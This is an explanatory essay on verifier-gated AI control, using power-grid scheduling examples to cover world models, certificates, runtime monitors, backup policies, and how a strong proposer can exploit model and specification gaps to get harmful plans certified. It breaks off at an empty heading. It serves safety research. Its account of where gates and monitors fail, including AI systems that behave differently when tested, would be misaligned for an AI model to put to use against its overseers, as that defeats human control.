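# Verifier-Gated Action Selection in Guaranteed-Safe AI: Does a Gate Restrict Optimization or Redirect It?

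## What is a verifier gate, and why put one between a powerful AI and the world?

A verifier gate sits between an AI system and the world and lets the system's plans run only if they pass a formal check. The check uses a mathematical description of the world to test whether each plan meets a written standard of acceptable outcomes. People have to trust the check, but they don't have to trust the AI that produces the plans or understand how it works, even if it is very capable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for designs that rely on such checks. In the same year, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set out to build a "gatekeeper" along these lines, with a budget of £59 million.

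### One schedule, from proposal to execution

An electricity grid is a useful example because engineers understand most of its physics and mistakes are expensive. A grid operator must match supply to demand minute by minute and keep voltages within narrow limits. Britain's operator, NESO, is already developing AI support for the instructions its control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries, under its *Volta programme*. An ARIA-funded team is working on safeguarded AI agents for power systems, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*.

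Suppose an operator goes further and lets an AI system write the whole schedule for the next six hours: which plants run, how hard, and when the batteries charge. This system, called the proposer, looks for a cheap schedule. It may be a language model or a neural network that learned by trial and error. One afternoon it submits a schedule that raises the export limits of several solar farms on a single local line, because solar power has no fuel cost. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) studies this kind of decision, where an AI agent requests a change in export limits and a physics-based gate approves or rejects it.

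Extra solar power pushes up the voltage on the line. To find out by how much, the operator needs a world model, a mathematical description of how actions affect the part of the world that matters. Without one, the operator could check only the schedule itself, such as whether it has the right format or asks a plant for more than its rated output, and not its consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model cover all future effects relevant to the safety standard, by overestimating them if feasible. It can leave out everything else. It also doesn't have to predict exactly when each household will switch on its kettle. It can allow for a whole set of possible behaviours, and the schedule then has to be safe under every one of them.

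The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability. Xia's specification requires that, after the change, the voltage at every point on the line lie between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value. A fuller specification might add that the chance of leaving that band within six hours must stay below one in a million. The specification separates acceptable schedules from unacceptable ones without regard to cost, and the proposer looks for the cheapest acceptable schedule.

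Along with the schedule, the proposer submits a certificate, which is evidence that a small trusted program, the verifier, can check. In the simplest case, the certificate is a proof that the schedule meets the specification in the world model, though weaker kinds of evidence can also serve. This works because checking a proof takes very little ingenuity, even when finding it took a great deal. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a proof checker needs a few hundred lines of human-written code, short enough for people to read and verify. An untrusted AI can therefore produce the proof. If it makes a mistake or tries to cheat, the worst it can produce is a certificate that fails the check, as long as the checker is sound.

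If the certificate is valid, the gate passes the schedule to the grid's controls; otherwise the schedule never runs. The proposer may revise a rejected schedule and try again. ARIA's original plans had the software return counterexamples or informative error messages for invalid proofs, so that AI systems could iterate until their outputs passed. After a rejection, somebody or something still has to run the grid. Xia's gate hands the rejected request to a human operator, with the failed check attached. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original thesis of ARIA's programme, calls instead for a backup policy, a more cautious controller that performs less well but satisfies the specification in a wider variety of situations. For the grid, this might mean holding the solar farms at their old limits and burning more gas. A backup is necessary wherever switching the controller off is dangerous,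 as in a moving car.

The certificate covers a fixed period, called its horizon, which here is six hours. During that time, a monitor can compare meter readings with the world model's predictions, and the backup policy takes over if the two diverge. When the six hours end, the next schedule needs its own certificate. Short horizons make verification easier because there is less future to reason about, but they leave later consequences outside the guarantee unless the specification covers them.

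The same pattern now appears well beyond grids. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026), for example, pairs an untrusted source of action sequences with a trusted verifier and a trusted solver that takes over where certification stops.

### Testing, boxing and gating

Instead of using a gate, an operator could test the scheduling AI on ten thousand past days, count the schedules that would have caused trouble, and deploy it if the count is low enough. AI developers do something similar with evaluations, or "evals", in which they put a finite set of questions to a model, sample its answers and estimate how often it misbehaves. Dalrymple objects that such a test can reveal a problem, but passing it gives little assurance about prompts outside the set, or about software that calls the model repeatedly in ways the testers never tried. Red-teaming, in which skilled people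 try to provoke unsafe behaviour, is a more inventive search, but people cannot try everything either.

A gate is meant to provide a guarantee that holds under every condition the world model allows, and there are usually infinitely many. For the grid, this means every combination of weather and demand within the modelled ranges, including ones that have never occurred.

Dalrymple and colleagues support the case against testing with two examples. ChatGPT's developer evaluated it for months, yet users found ways round its precautions within a day of release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Both examples show that trial and error leaves failures behind, but they are weaker evidence that a gate would catch those failures. Nobody has a formal specification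 of harmless conversation, as Dalrymple and colleagues more or less concede when they discuss how hard it would be to formalise "harmful" advice. Bridges also differ from planning systems in that they don't search for flaws their engineers missed.

More tellingly, they argue that testing depends on assumptions that may not hold. Testing can also produce a number, since a million miles without an intervention suggests a failure rate below about one in a million miles. But this inference holds only while road conditions resemble those in the test, and it fails if, say, human drivers grow more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars. It fails more badly if the system can recognise a test and behave differently during it. A gate avoids this last problem because its certificate is about the plan, not the planner. A sound proof that a schedule keeps voltages in range is equally good whether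 the schedule came from a well-meaning system, a deceptive one or a random number generator. *Containment Verification* (2026) pursues a similar guarantee for the software that mediates an AI agent's actions, one that holds whatever the AI's capability, training or strategy. The gate still relies on assumptions about the world, but they are written down in the world model, where outsiders can dispute them.

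An older proposal for handling an untrusted AI is to confine it. Work on "boxing" limits the channels through which a system can affect the world, for example by denying it an internet connection or allowing it only short written answers to a human. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a gate resembles a box, but say the difference is that a gate examines what comes through a channel rather than restricting the type of channel. A boxed scheduler that can only print a page of text may still print a schedule that damages the grid if the operator follows it, whereas a gated scheduler may control thousands of devices directly so long as each plan passes the gate. The two are easy to combine, and a gate arguably requires some boxing, since its guarantee is worthless if the scheduler can reach the grid by another route.

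### Where the idea comes from

Engineers put verified monitors around untrusted controllers long before anyone proposed them for advanced AI. Xia traces the idea to "simplex" architectures in control engineering and to safety "shields" for learning agents. In AI safety, it grew out of an argument about what advanced AI would look like. Much early writing pictured a single agent that forms its own goals, plans in secret and then acts. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposes splitting those roles. Generative models produce many plans on request, most of which are discarded; independent critics help people choose among the rest; and separate systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under monitoring. Any of these systems may be highly capable, but safety is supposed to come from the relations between them.

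The critics in Drexler's scheme compare and evaluate, but they do not prove anything. The formal version came from David Dalrymple (known online as davidad). His post of 20 December 2022, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, separated three activities: learning a world model and eliciting what people want, planning against that model, and acting in real time. Verification against the model would decide which policies were fit to deploy. (Drexler's write-up appeared in 2023, but Dalrymple credits him with the earlier idea of separating specification, problem-solving and solution-checking.) Dalrymple acknowledges that the plan depends on several unproven hypotheses, including that people could fully understand a sufficiently accurate world model. He adds that if any of them is false, the failure would show before deployment and the plan would end in "a flop rather than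 a catastrophe". That is plausible if the failure is an inability to find proofs, but much less obvious if the world model looks complete and is not.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, turned the proposal into a general definition in 2024. ARIA's programme, which Dalrymple directed at first, aimed to show that the approach could work in at least one narrow domain, with grid balancing among the candidates. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), uses "gatekeeper" broadly to cover the model, the specification, and the AI components that propose policies and generate guarantees. The narrower word "gate" is more useful when the concern is the AI that proposes policies. The programme has since turned towards verification tools and cybersecurity, partly because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had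 become less likely (Ammann 2026, *Safeguarded AI*).

The wider field treats the approach as a research direction. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, lists "guaranteed safety by design" among the ways to build trustworthy systems. It also states that current methods cannot provide strong assurances about how frontier AI systems behave.

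### Optimization and the two gaps

Optimization here means searching through options for one that scores as high as possible on some measure. The scheduling AI optimizes when it searches many schedules for the cheapest. More search tends to produce a more extreme result, and measures are least reliable for extreme options. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once a person or machine optimizes it. Song and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that learns from users' approval and ends up pandering to their opinions. Approval tracked the quality of answers well enough until training made approval the target.

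A gate relies on a world model to stand in for the world and a specification to stand in for what people want. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), on AI agents in the physical world, notes that formal guarantees hold only relative to a system model and a specification, and that writing a correct specification is error-prone. Similarly, the verification gate in the tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) checks a solver's result only with respect to the specified model and data.

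A model gap is a difference between the world model and the world that lets a harmful plan obtain a certificate. Suppose the operator's records understate the impedance of the cable that serves the solar farms. The model predicts a voltage of 1.04 times nominal and the proof contains no errors, but the true voltage reaches 1.07. Xia notes that gates of this kind establish whether an action keeps the grid safe if the world model is right, but not whether the model is right. A specification gap is a harm that the specification fails to forbid. Suppose the specification covers voltages and line loads but doesn't cover who loses power. A schedule could then keep every voltage in range by disconnecting the same rural district every evening. The two gaps can be distinguished by whether a perfect world model would have stopped the plan. It would have in the cable example, but not in the rural district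 example.

The plans that the gate would accept form the certified set, which includes some harmful plans because of the gaps. How much this matters depends on how the proposer chooses. For example, a gate might check a million possible schedules, of which a thousand are harmful, and refuse 990 of the harmful ones and nothing else. A schedule drawn at random from those that pass then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 without the gate. A weak proposer that looks at a hundred passing schedules at random and picks the cheapest will hardly ever come across a harmful one. But the ten harmful schedules that pass might also be the ten cheapest of the million, perhaps because they save money by overloading a cable whose weakness the model omits. A proposer strong enough to search the whole set will then pick a harmful schedule every time, even if its only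 aim is to cut costs.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the system behind it is a strong planner. They also require that it be possible to satisfy a specification completely, to "relieve optimisation pressure". Once a schedule is safe enough, a higher safety score gains nothing. This removes one incentive to distort the safety measure but leaves the pressure to cut costs unchanged. A commenter on davidad's post raised this difficulty in 2022, observing that anything capable of finding an acceptable policy also puts "adversarial pressure on your theorem". The commenter hoped for a small worked example in which only policies that optimize in some new, milder way would pass, and reported that davidad thought such an example possible.

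A gate might weaken the search for extreme plans, or it might redirect that search to the harmful plans that still pass. Either could happen even if the gate works exactly as its designers intended and never accepts a false proof.

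## How does the gate decide whether a plan may run?

A gate runs a plan only if the plan's worst-case risk is small enough. The world model supplies a set of probability distributions over what might happen if the plan runs. The verifier checks that the plan's probability of violating the safety specification stays at or below a threshold under every distribution in the set. If C is the set and δ is the threshold, the rule is:

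Accept the plan if P(violation | plan) ≤ δ for every P in C.

Suppose a schedule has a 0.5% chance of breaking the voltage limits under one distribution and a 3% chance under another. Its worst-case risk is at least 3%, so a gate with a 2% threshold blocks it, no matter how unlikely the operator thinks the second distribution is.

This rule is one instance of a broader definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give in the appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as a combination of a policy, a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on past observations and actions, so a fixed schedule is a very simple policy. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over states and observations. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing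 of a policy with a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number and returns a set of possible values, such as an interval. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's output lies in "some permissible set".

The acceptance rule follows if the number is the worst-case probability of a violation and the permissible set contains every interval whose upper end is at most δ. The gate then refuses a plan unless the verifier establishes that its risk is at most δ. For example, if the verifier can establish only that the risk is between 0 and 5%, a gate with a 2% threshold refuses the plan, even if the true risk is 1%. The definition also allows verifiers that never finish but produce ever more accurate estimates, and gates that accept an estimated risk instead of a proved limit.

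People have to choose δ because the mathematics does not determine it. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. Dalrymple also planned to fund social scientists to develop ways of setting acceptable thresholds.

### Why use a set of distributions?

A credal set is a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one. It is useful when the evidence narrows a probability to a range but doesn't determine its exact value. For example, an operator's records may show that the chance of the wind dropping in the next hour is between 30% and 40%, but give no reason to prefer 34% to 37%. If the operator picked one figure anyway, the verifier's answer would look more exact than the evidence behind it. At the opposite extreme, a gate that ignored probabilities and required safety against every conceivable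 event would reject every plan, because no schedule is safe if all power stations fail at once.

A credal set keeps probabilities where there is evidence for them and uses the worst case for the rest. Human behaviour is an obvious candidate for the worst case, because Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both accurate and readable.

Computer scientists study the same structure as a robust Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a system by its states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state. The robust version replaces the exact probabilities with a set of possible ones. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, presents the problem as a game against an imaginary adversary, "nature", that picks the least favourable probabilities in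 the set. A 2026 introduction with the same main title describes how to build the set from data by including all transition probabilities that are plausible given a dataset, such as those within a small distance of the best estimate.

A plan's worst-case risk depends on whether the unknown probabilities can change from one step to the next. Suppose a plan fails only if the wind drops in the first hour but not in the second, and the chance of a drop is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. If that chance is the same in both hours, the risk is highest when it is 0.5, which gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If the chance can differ between hours, the worst case is 0.9 in the first hour and 0.1 in the second. The chance of no drop in the second hour is then 0.9, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

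Modellers often allow the freer choice because it makes the calculation manageable. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that finding the worst case is NP-hard for general sets, meaning that no known efficient method always works. Researchers therefore commonly assume that the set splits into independent parts, one for each state. This assumption can only enlarge the set, so it may make the gate refuse an acceptable plan, but it never makes the gate accept one that the original set would have ruled out.

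### What the levels separate

The gate's acceptance of a plan is only as trustworthy as the components behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
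| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Verdicts of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, with a black-box AI as interpreter | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Random tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly abstract from physics | Formal logic, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | Automated attacks guided by the system's responses |
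| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by humans | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, with likely failures explored first |
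| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unexplored after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The levels of the world-model scale differ mainly in how far people can examine the assumptions. Nobody can read a black-box simulator, whereas experts have gone through every part of a level 3 model. Level 5 makes no assumptions about the world, which suits claims that don't depend on the world, such as that a program sorts any list correctly.

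The specification scale mixes two properties of a specification: how much it covers of what people care about, and how precisely they can inspect it. A voltage limit belongs at level 3 because it is exact but narrow. A level 4 specification can refer to a concept like "injury", but a neural network classifies what counts as an injury.

Verifiers at levels 1 to 5 look for failures and may miss some. Those at levels 6 and 7 would miss none given unlimited time. Only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 give a dependable figure after a finite time, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need one of these three levels. They add that level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people need to understand only the program that checks it. In the plans for ARIA, Dalrymple aimed for world models at levels 2 to 4 and verifiers at levels 7 to 9.

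A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low level on another. A level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator proves something only about the simulator. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a single system to mix levels, with rigorous models of its machinery and looser models of the people around it. If a plan depends on how those people react, it is held only to the looser standard.

### Why checking is easier than finding

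A level 9 verifier needs a proof for every plan it passes, and the proposer does the hard work of finding that proof. Computer scientists use the term "certifying algorithm" for a program that supplies easily checked evidence with each answer.

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to check the verification software itself. Verification tools can go wrong because of ordinary bugs, unsound shortcuts, rounding errors and faults in third-party software. A certificate protects against all of these, as well as against an untrusted proposer.

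To certify an upper limit on the chance of reaching a bad state, Chatterjee and colleagues use a list with one number for each state. Bad states get the number 1. Every other state's number must be at least the average of the numbers at its possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, whichever action the system takes. If the list passes, each number is an upper limit on the chance of ever reaching a bad state from that state. Finding good numbers is hard because each depends on the numbers at the next states, which depend on others in turn, but checking them takes only one comparison with that average for each state and action. The team proved the method sound in a proof assistant, generated a verified checker from it, and used the checker to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark collection.

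Some evidence is harder to check. A "witnessing subsystem" is a fragment of a model that is enough by itself to show that a probability is at least a given value. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (2019) points out that verifying such a fragment is as hard as solving the original problem. A gate given such evidence would have to repeat the proposer's work.

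Local comparisons also become impractical when there are too many states. A thousand switches, each on or off, have 2^1000 possible settings, and a voltage can take infinitely many values. The verifier then has to check all states at once using a formula. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) does this by restricting its models and certificates to polynomials and passing the resulting inequalities to an automated solver. The solver is a complicated program, so either people have to trust it or it has to produce its own proof. Dalrymple's list of useful certificates includes two formats for proofs from solvers.

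### A reserve that must not run out

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value, like the money of a gambler who plays only fair or losing games. A supermartingale certificate gives each state a danger score that does not rise on average as the plan runs.

Suppose a grid operator keeps a reserve of stored energy. Each hour the reserve falls by one unit with probability at most 0.4, and otherwise rises by one unit. Reaching zero is unsafe, and the gate's threshold is 2%. The proposer prefers to sell stored energy and start with 5 units, but it also has a more expensive plan that starts with 10. It submits the same certificate with both plans, the function B(i) = (2/3)^i, where i is the number of units in the reserve.

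The verifier has four things to check. They are Mallik and Žikelić's conditions, rescaled so that the unsafe state scores 1:

1. B is never negative.
2. B is at least 1 when the reserve is empty.
3. B is at most 0.02 at the start of the plan.
4. From any other level of the reserve, the expected value of B an hour later is no higher than its value now, for every probability that the credal set allows.

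The first two follow immediately from (2/3)^0 = 1. For the fourth, a fall multiplies B by 3/2 and a rise multiplies it by 2/3. If a fall has probability 0.4, the expected multiplier is 0.4 × 3/2 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so B stays level on average. If a fall is less likely, the expected multiplier is below 1. This calculation therefore covers every level of the reserve and every distribution in the credal set, although finding (2/3)^i takes some skill.

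These checks limit the risk because B can't rise on average. If we hold B at 1 once the reserve runs out, its expected value at any later time is still no higher than its starting value. That expected value is also at least the probability that the reserve has run out by then, because B is 1 in those cases and never negative in the others. So that probability can't exceed B's starting value, however long the plan runs. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) applies to systems controlled by neural networks.

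From 10 units, B starts at (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%, and the gate accepts the plan. From 5 units, B starts at (2/3)^5, or about 13.2%, and the gate rejects it. No other certificate could justify accepting the 5-unit plan, because its risk is exactly (2/3)^5 when falls have probability 0.4.

In less tidy problems, the gate might refuse a safe plan because the proposer failed to find a good certificate, or because none of the permitted kind exists. Researchers call a method complete if every true claim of the relevant type has a certificate. Chatterjee and colleagues proved completeness for models with finitely many states, and *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) proved it for a broad class of properties in more general probabilistic systems. Even with a complete method, the proposer may fail to find the certificate for a true claim.

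Now suppose the true probability of a fall is 0.45. The chance that a reserve starting at 10 units runs out is then (0.45/0.55)^10, or 13.4%, nearly eight times the certified limit. This is a model gap, since the guarantee covers only worlds in which the probability of a fall is at most 0.4.

The operator could widen the credal set to include 0.45, but the smallest reserve that meets the 2% threshold would then double, from 10 units to 20. If the set included 0.5, no reserve would be large enough, because a reserve that is as likely to fall as to rise eventually runs out.

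Mallik and Žikelić extend these certificates to models with unknown parameters, such as a failure rate known only to lie in a range. Their conditions must hold for every value in the range. In one version, the controller's strategy may depend on the parameter. An operator who doesn't know the failure rate couldn't follow such a strategy, so a gate would have to require a single plan that works for all values.

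### How far ahead the certificate looks

The reserve certificate has no time limit, but most plans need only a finite horizon. Over six hours, a reserve of 10 units can't run out, because it loses at most one unit an hour. A reserve of 5 units can run out in that time only by falling in each of the first five hours, which has probability 0.4^5, or about 1.0%. A gate with a six-hour horizon and a 2% threshold would therefore accept the plan it rejected with no time limit. Over seven hours, the risk rises to 2.3% and the gate would reject the plan. The decision depends on the horizon as well as the threshold, so a 2% limit needs a stated period.

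Risk also builds up when the operator renews short certificates. If the gate allows each six-hour plan a 2% risk, fifty plans in a row take twelve and a half days and can carry a combined risk of up to 64%. An operator who wants a yearly limit therefore needs a much stricter threshold for each plan. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) derives an upper limit on the risk of failure within a given number of steps, and that limit also rises towards 100% as the number of steps grows.

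Errors in the world model build up in a similar way. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model whose probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε. A plan that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If each step is an hour and ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is 99.4% over six hours but 49% over thirty days. The formula is useful for comparing horizons, although an operator rarely has a reliable value for ε.

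Even over a short horizon, certifying a policy in advance means covering every situation it might meet, and the number of situations can grow exponentially. Dalrymple suggests building a fast verifier into the controller to check only the current situation.

A plan can meet its own deadline and still make the next plan too risky. After six hours, the reserve that started at 5 units may be down to 1, and from there even the next hour carries a 40% risk, so every ordinary plan would fail the check. The specification should therefore require each plan to end in a state from which it is still possible to continue safely.

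### Monitoring and the switch to a backup

A monitor that compares readings with the world model can catch some mismatches at once. If the model allows the reserve to drop by only one unit in an hour and it drops by two, the model is wrong. A wrong probability is harder to spot, since a run of bad hours may just be bad luck.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for this harder case. The monitor places imaginary bets that the certificate's score will rise by more than the certificate allows. It starts with one unit of money and stakes part of it on each new observation. As long as the certificate's condition holds, the bets do not make money on average, so the monitor's balance is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the balance then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The monitor raises an alarm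 at 20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% however long it runs.

No such limit applies to missed alarms. Giacobbe and colleagues tested three versions of the monitor on simulated systems whose behaviour they had altered. In a heating system with 12% heat loss, the best version raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 732 observations. With 8% heat loss, it again raised an alarm in every run but took 3,043 observations. When they weakened another controller by 5%, the certificate's condition failed at every step, yet each version raised an alarm in fewer than half of its runs. When they weakened it by 20%, all three versions raised an alarm in every run.

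The reserve example shows why small errors are hard to catch in time. If falls have probability 0.45 instead of 0.4, the best stake is a twelfth of the monitor's money each hour. The money then grows so slowly that an alarm takes roughly 600 hours on average. When the reserve does run out, it takes 100 hours on average, long before a typical alarm. If the probability of a fall jumped to 0.8, a monitor with a suitable stake would raise the alarm after about ten hours, while the reserve would last about seventeen. This kind of monitoring therefore protects against large changes much better than against a model that was always slightly too optimistic.

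Giacobbe and colleagues leave the response to an alarm for future work. In Dalrymple's design, the system switches to the backup policy, which has to take over while it can still keep the system safe. Suppose the backup is to buy expensive power, so that the reserve falls with probability at most 0.3 each hour. The matching certificate is (3/7)^i, which gives a risk of 1.4% from 5 units and 3.4% from 4. To stay within the 2% threshold, the system has to switch by the time the reserve reaches 5 units.

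A switch at 5 units improves safety more than the statistical monitor does. The reserve must pass through 5 to get from 10 to zero, so the total risk is at most 1.4% whatever the original plan does. If the true probability is 0.45, the reserve has a 37% chance of ever reaching 5 units, and the overall risk of running out is about 0.5%. The operator only needs to read the level of the reserve, without having to discover that the model was wrong.

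The guarantee now depends on the backup, including the assumption that expensive power will be available when the operator needs it. Dalrymple and colleagues, in their example of a self-driving car, give the backup a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings, and they allow for several layers of backup. A backup works for a reserve that drains one unit at a time, or for a car that can pull over. It does not help with a plan whose first step is irreversible, such as releasing a chemical into a river, because by the time a monitor reacts there is no safe state to return to.

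## What happens to the search for plans when only certified plans may run?

A gate removes some of the proposer's options but doesn't change how the proposer chooses among the rest. Without a gate, a scheduling AI that wants to cut costs looks for the highest-scoring schedule of all, where the score is the money a schedule saves. With a gate, it looks for the highest-scoring schedule that can obtain a certificate. If X is the set of all plans, K is the certified set and U(x) is the score of plan x, the problem changes from

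maximize U(x) over all x in X

to

maximize U(x) over all x in K.

The best score in K can't exceed the best score in X, so the gate may reduce the operator's savings. But U still ranks the certified plans as before, and the proposer's goal is still to find the best one. A rejection only uses up computing time. If the gate returns a reason for each rejection, the proposer may find the best certified plan sooner than by trial and error.

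The gate's guarantee holds however the proposer chooses, because every plan in K has a worst-case risk of at most δ in the world model. Persuasion doesn't help the proposer either. davidad explains in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies* that even a superintelligence could argue only that its plan satisfies the specification. Arguments about what people should want belong to the stage when the specification is drafted, before the superintelligence is involved.

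The guarantee holds no matter how much the proposer searches, because it covers every plan in the set. A statement about the average plan, such as "99.9% of certified schedules would do no serious harm in the real world", is reassuring only if the proposer picks more or less at random.

Search also tends to use up any safety margin the gate allows. In the earlier example, the energy reserve falls by one unit an hour with probability at most 0.4. With a 2% threshold, a reserve of 10 units passes and a reserve of 9 fails, so a proposer that maximizes energy sales will start with exactly 10. If the true probability of a fall is 0.45, the risk from 10 units is 13.4%, while the risk from a more cautious 20 units is only 1.8%. The gate would have certified both plans, but the 10-unit plan leaves no margin for the model's error.

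### From the proposer's habits to a bound on harm

Suppose a proposer draws its plans at random from some fixed distribution. A fraction b of the plans it submits are harmful, and a fraction p pass the gate. Then

P(harmful | accepted) = P(harmful and accepted) / P(accepted) ≤ b/p.

The inequality holds because the plans that are both harmful and accepted can't outnumber the harmful ones. If 0.1% of submitted plans are harmful and 10% are accepted, at most 1% of accepted plans are harmful.

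This bound holds for any gate, even one that passes every harmful plan and rejects only harmless ones. It therefore gets weaker as the gate gets stricter, and if p is smaller than b, it exceeds 100% and is useless. To get a tighter estimate, the operator needs to know how often the gate misses a harmful plan. If the gate passes a fraction f of harmful plans, the harmful share of accepted plans is exactly bf/p. A gate that passed plans at random would have f equal to p, so the share would remain at b.

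The operator could estimate b and p by examining a sample of the proposer's plans. The estimates hold only while the proposer draws plans from the same distribution. If its developers replace it, train it on the gate's verdicts or let it search longer, both numbers can change.

No such bound protects the operator from a maximizer, which submits the highest-scoring plan it can find. If that plan is harmful, the maximizer's b is 100%, however rare harmful plans are among those it considered.

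### A million plans

The risk grows as the search goes from a single random draw to an exhaustive search. For example, suppose there are 1,000,000 possible plans, of which 50,000 are harmful, and a strict gate passes only 10,000 plans, of which 10 are harmful. Suppose also that every harmful plan scores higher than every safe one, perhaps because the harmful plans save money by skipping precautions.

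The b/p bound is useless here because b is 5% and p is 1%. But the gate itself is very good. It stops all but one in 5,000 harmful plans, and only 0.1% of the plans that pass are harmful.

The proposer now draws N plans at random and submits the one with the highest score. With the gate, it draws all N from the plans that pass. Because harmful plans outscore safe ones, it submits a harmful plan whenever at least one of the N is harmful. The chance of this is 1 − 0.95^N without the gate and 1 − 0.999^N with it.

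| Plans compared (N) | Chance of a harmful choice, no gate | Chance of a harmful choice, with gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | 99.3% |

The gate gives the operator of a weak proposer a lot of protection and makes a harmful choice much harder to reach by random search. Only one plan in a hundred passes, so a proposer needs about 500,000 draws from the full million to collect 5,000 that pass. Without the gate, 100 draws carry about the same risk, so the gate multiplies the number of draws needed to reach that risk by roughly 5,000.

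That protection depends on random search. A proposer that has learned what the gate accepts can skip the plans that would fail, which weakens the protection by a factor of 100. A proposer that can solve directly for the cheapest certified plan needs no sampling and submits a harmful plan every time.

For moderate searches, the best of N random draws is harmful at most N times as often as a single draw, since it can be harmful only if at least one of the N is. With the gate, the risk is at most 1% for 10 draws and 10% for 100. The operator gets most of the benefit of searching early on, while most of the danger in this example comes with the last few per cent of savings. The best of 10 random certified plans beats about 91% of the certified set on average, and the best of 100 beats about 99%.

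### Does a high score go with harm?

The example assumed that harmful plans always score highest. If the gate and proposer stay the same but scores are unrelated to harm, the highest-scoring certified plan has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, however many plans the proposer compares. If harmful plans always score lowest, more search makes the choice safer, because the proposer submits a harmful plan only if it has drawn nothing else.

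Intermediate cases are easy to calculate if each harmful plan's score is distributed like the highest of m safe plans' scores. A harmful plan then has m times a safe plan's chance of scoring highest. With 10 harmful and 9,990 safe plans in the certified set, the chance that the highest-scoring plan is harmful is 10m/(10m + 9,990). This is 1% if m is 10, 9% if m is 100 and 50% if m is 1,000. Even an exhaustive search is fairly safe in this model unless harmful plans have a very large scoring advantage.

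A modest scoring advantage for harmful plans is more serious if it grows towards the top of the range. Suppose the scores of safe and harmful plans follow bell curves of the same width, but the harmful average is one standard deviation higher. Among plans that score three standard deviations above the safe average, about 1% are harmful. At eight standard deviations, 64% are. Fewer than one plan in 100 trillion scores that high, so random sampling would almost never find one, but a strong optimizer might.

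Theoretical work on Goodhart's law also finds that extreme values are decisive. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on how often it differs very widely from the goal it stands in for. Over-optimization may merely stop helping (the weak form of the law) or do active harm (the strong form). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign form. It also drops the assumption of independence, which makes it more relevant to a gate, because harm and savings may well have a common cause.

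Such a link is plausible in practice because spare capacity, maintenance and backup power all cost money, so a schedule without them looks cheap. If the world model leaves out the reason for a precaution, a plan without that precaution can be both certified and unusually cheap. Some harms waste money, such as burning fuel for no purpose, and a cost-cutting proposer avoids those anyway. An operator therefore has to find out whether the cheapest certified plans are more dangerous than the rest, and can't do so just by counting harmful plans.

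### Quantilizers limit the search itself

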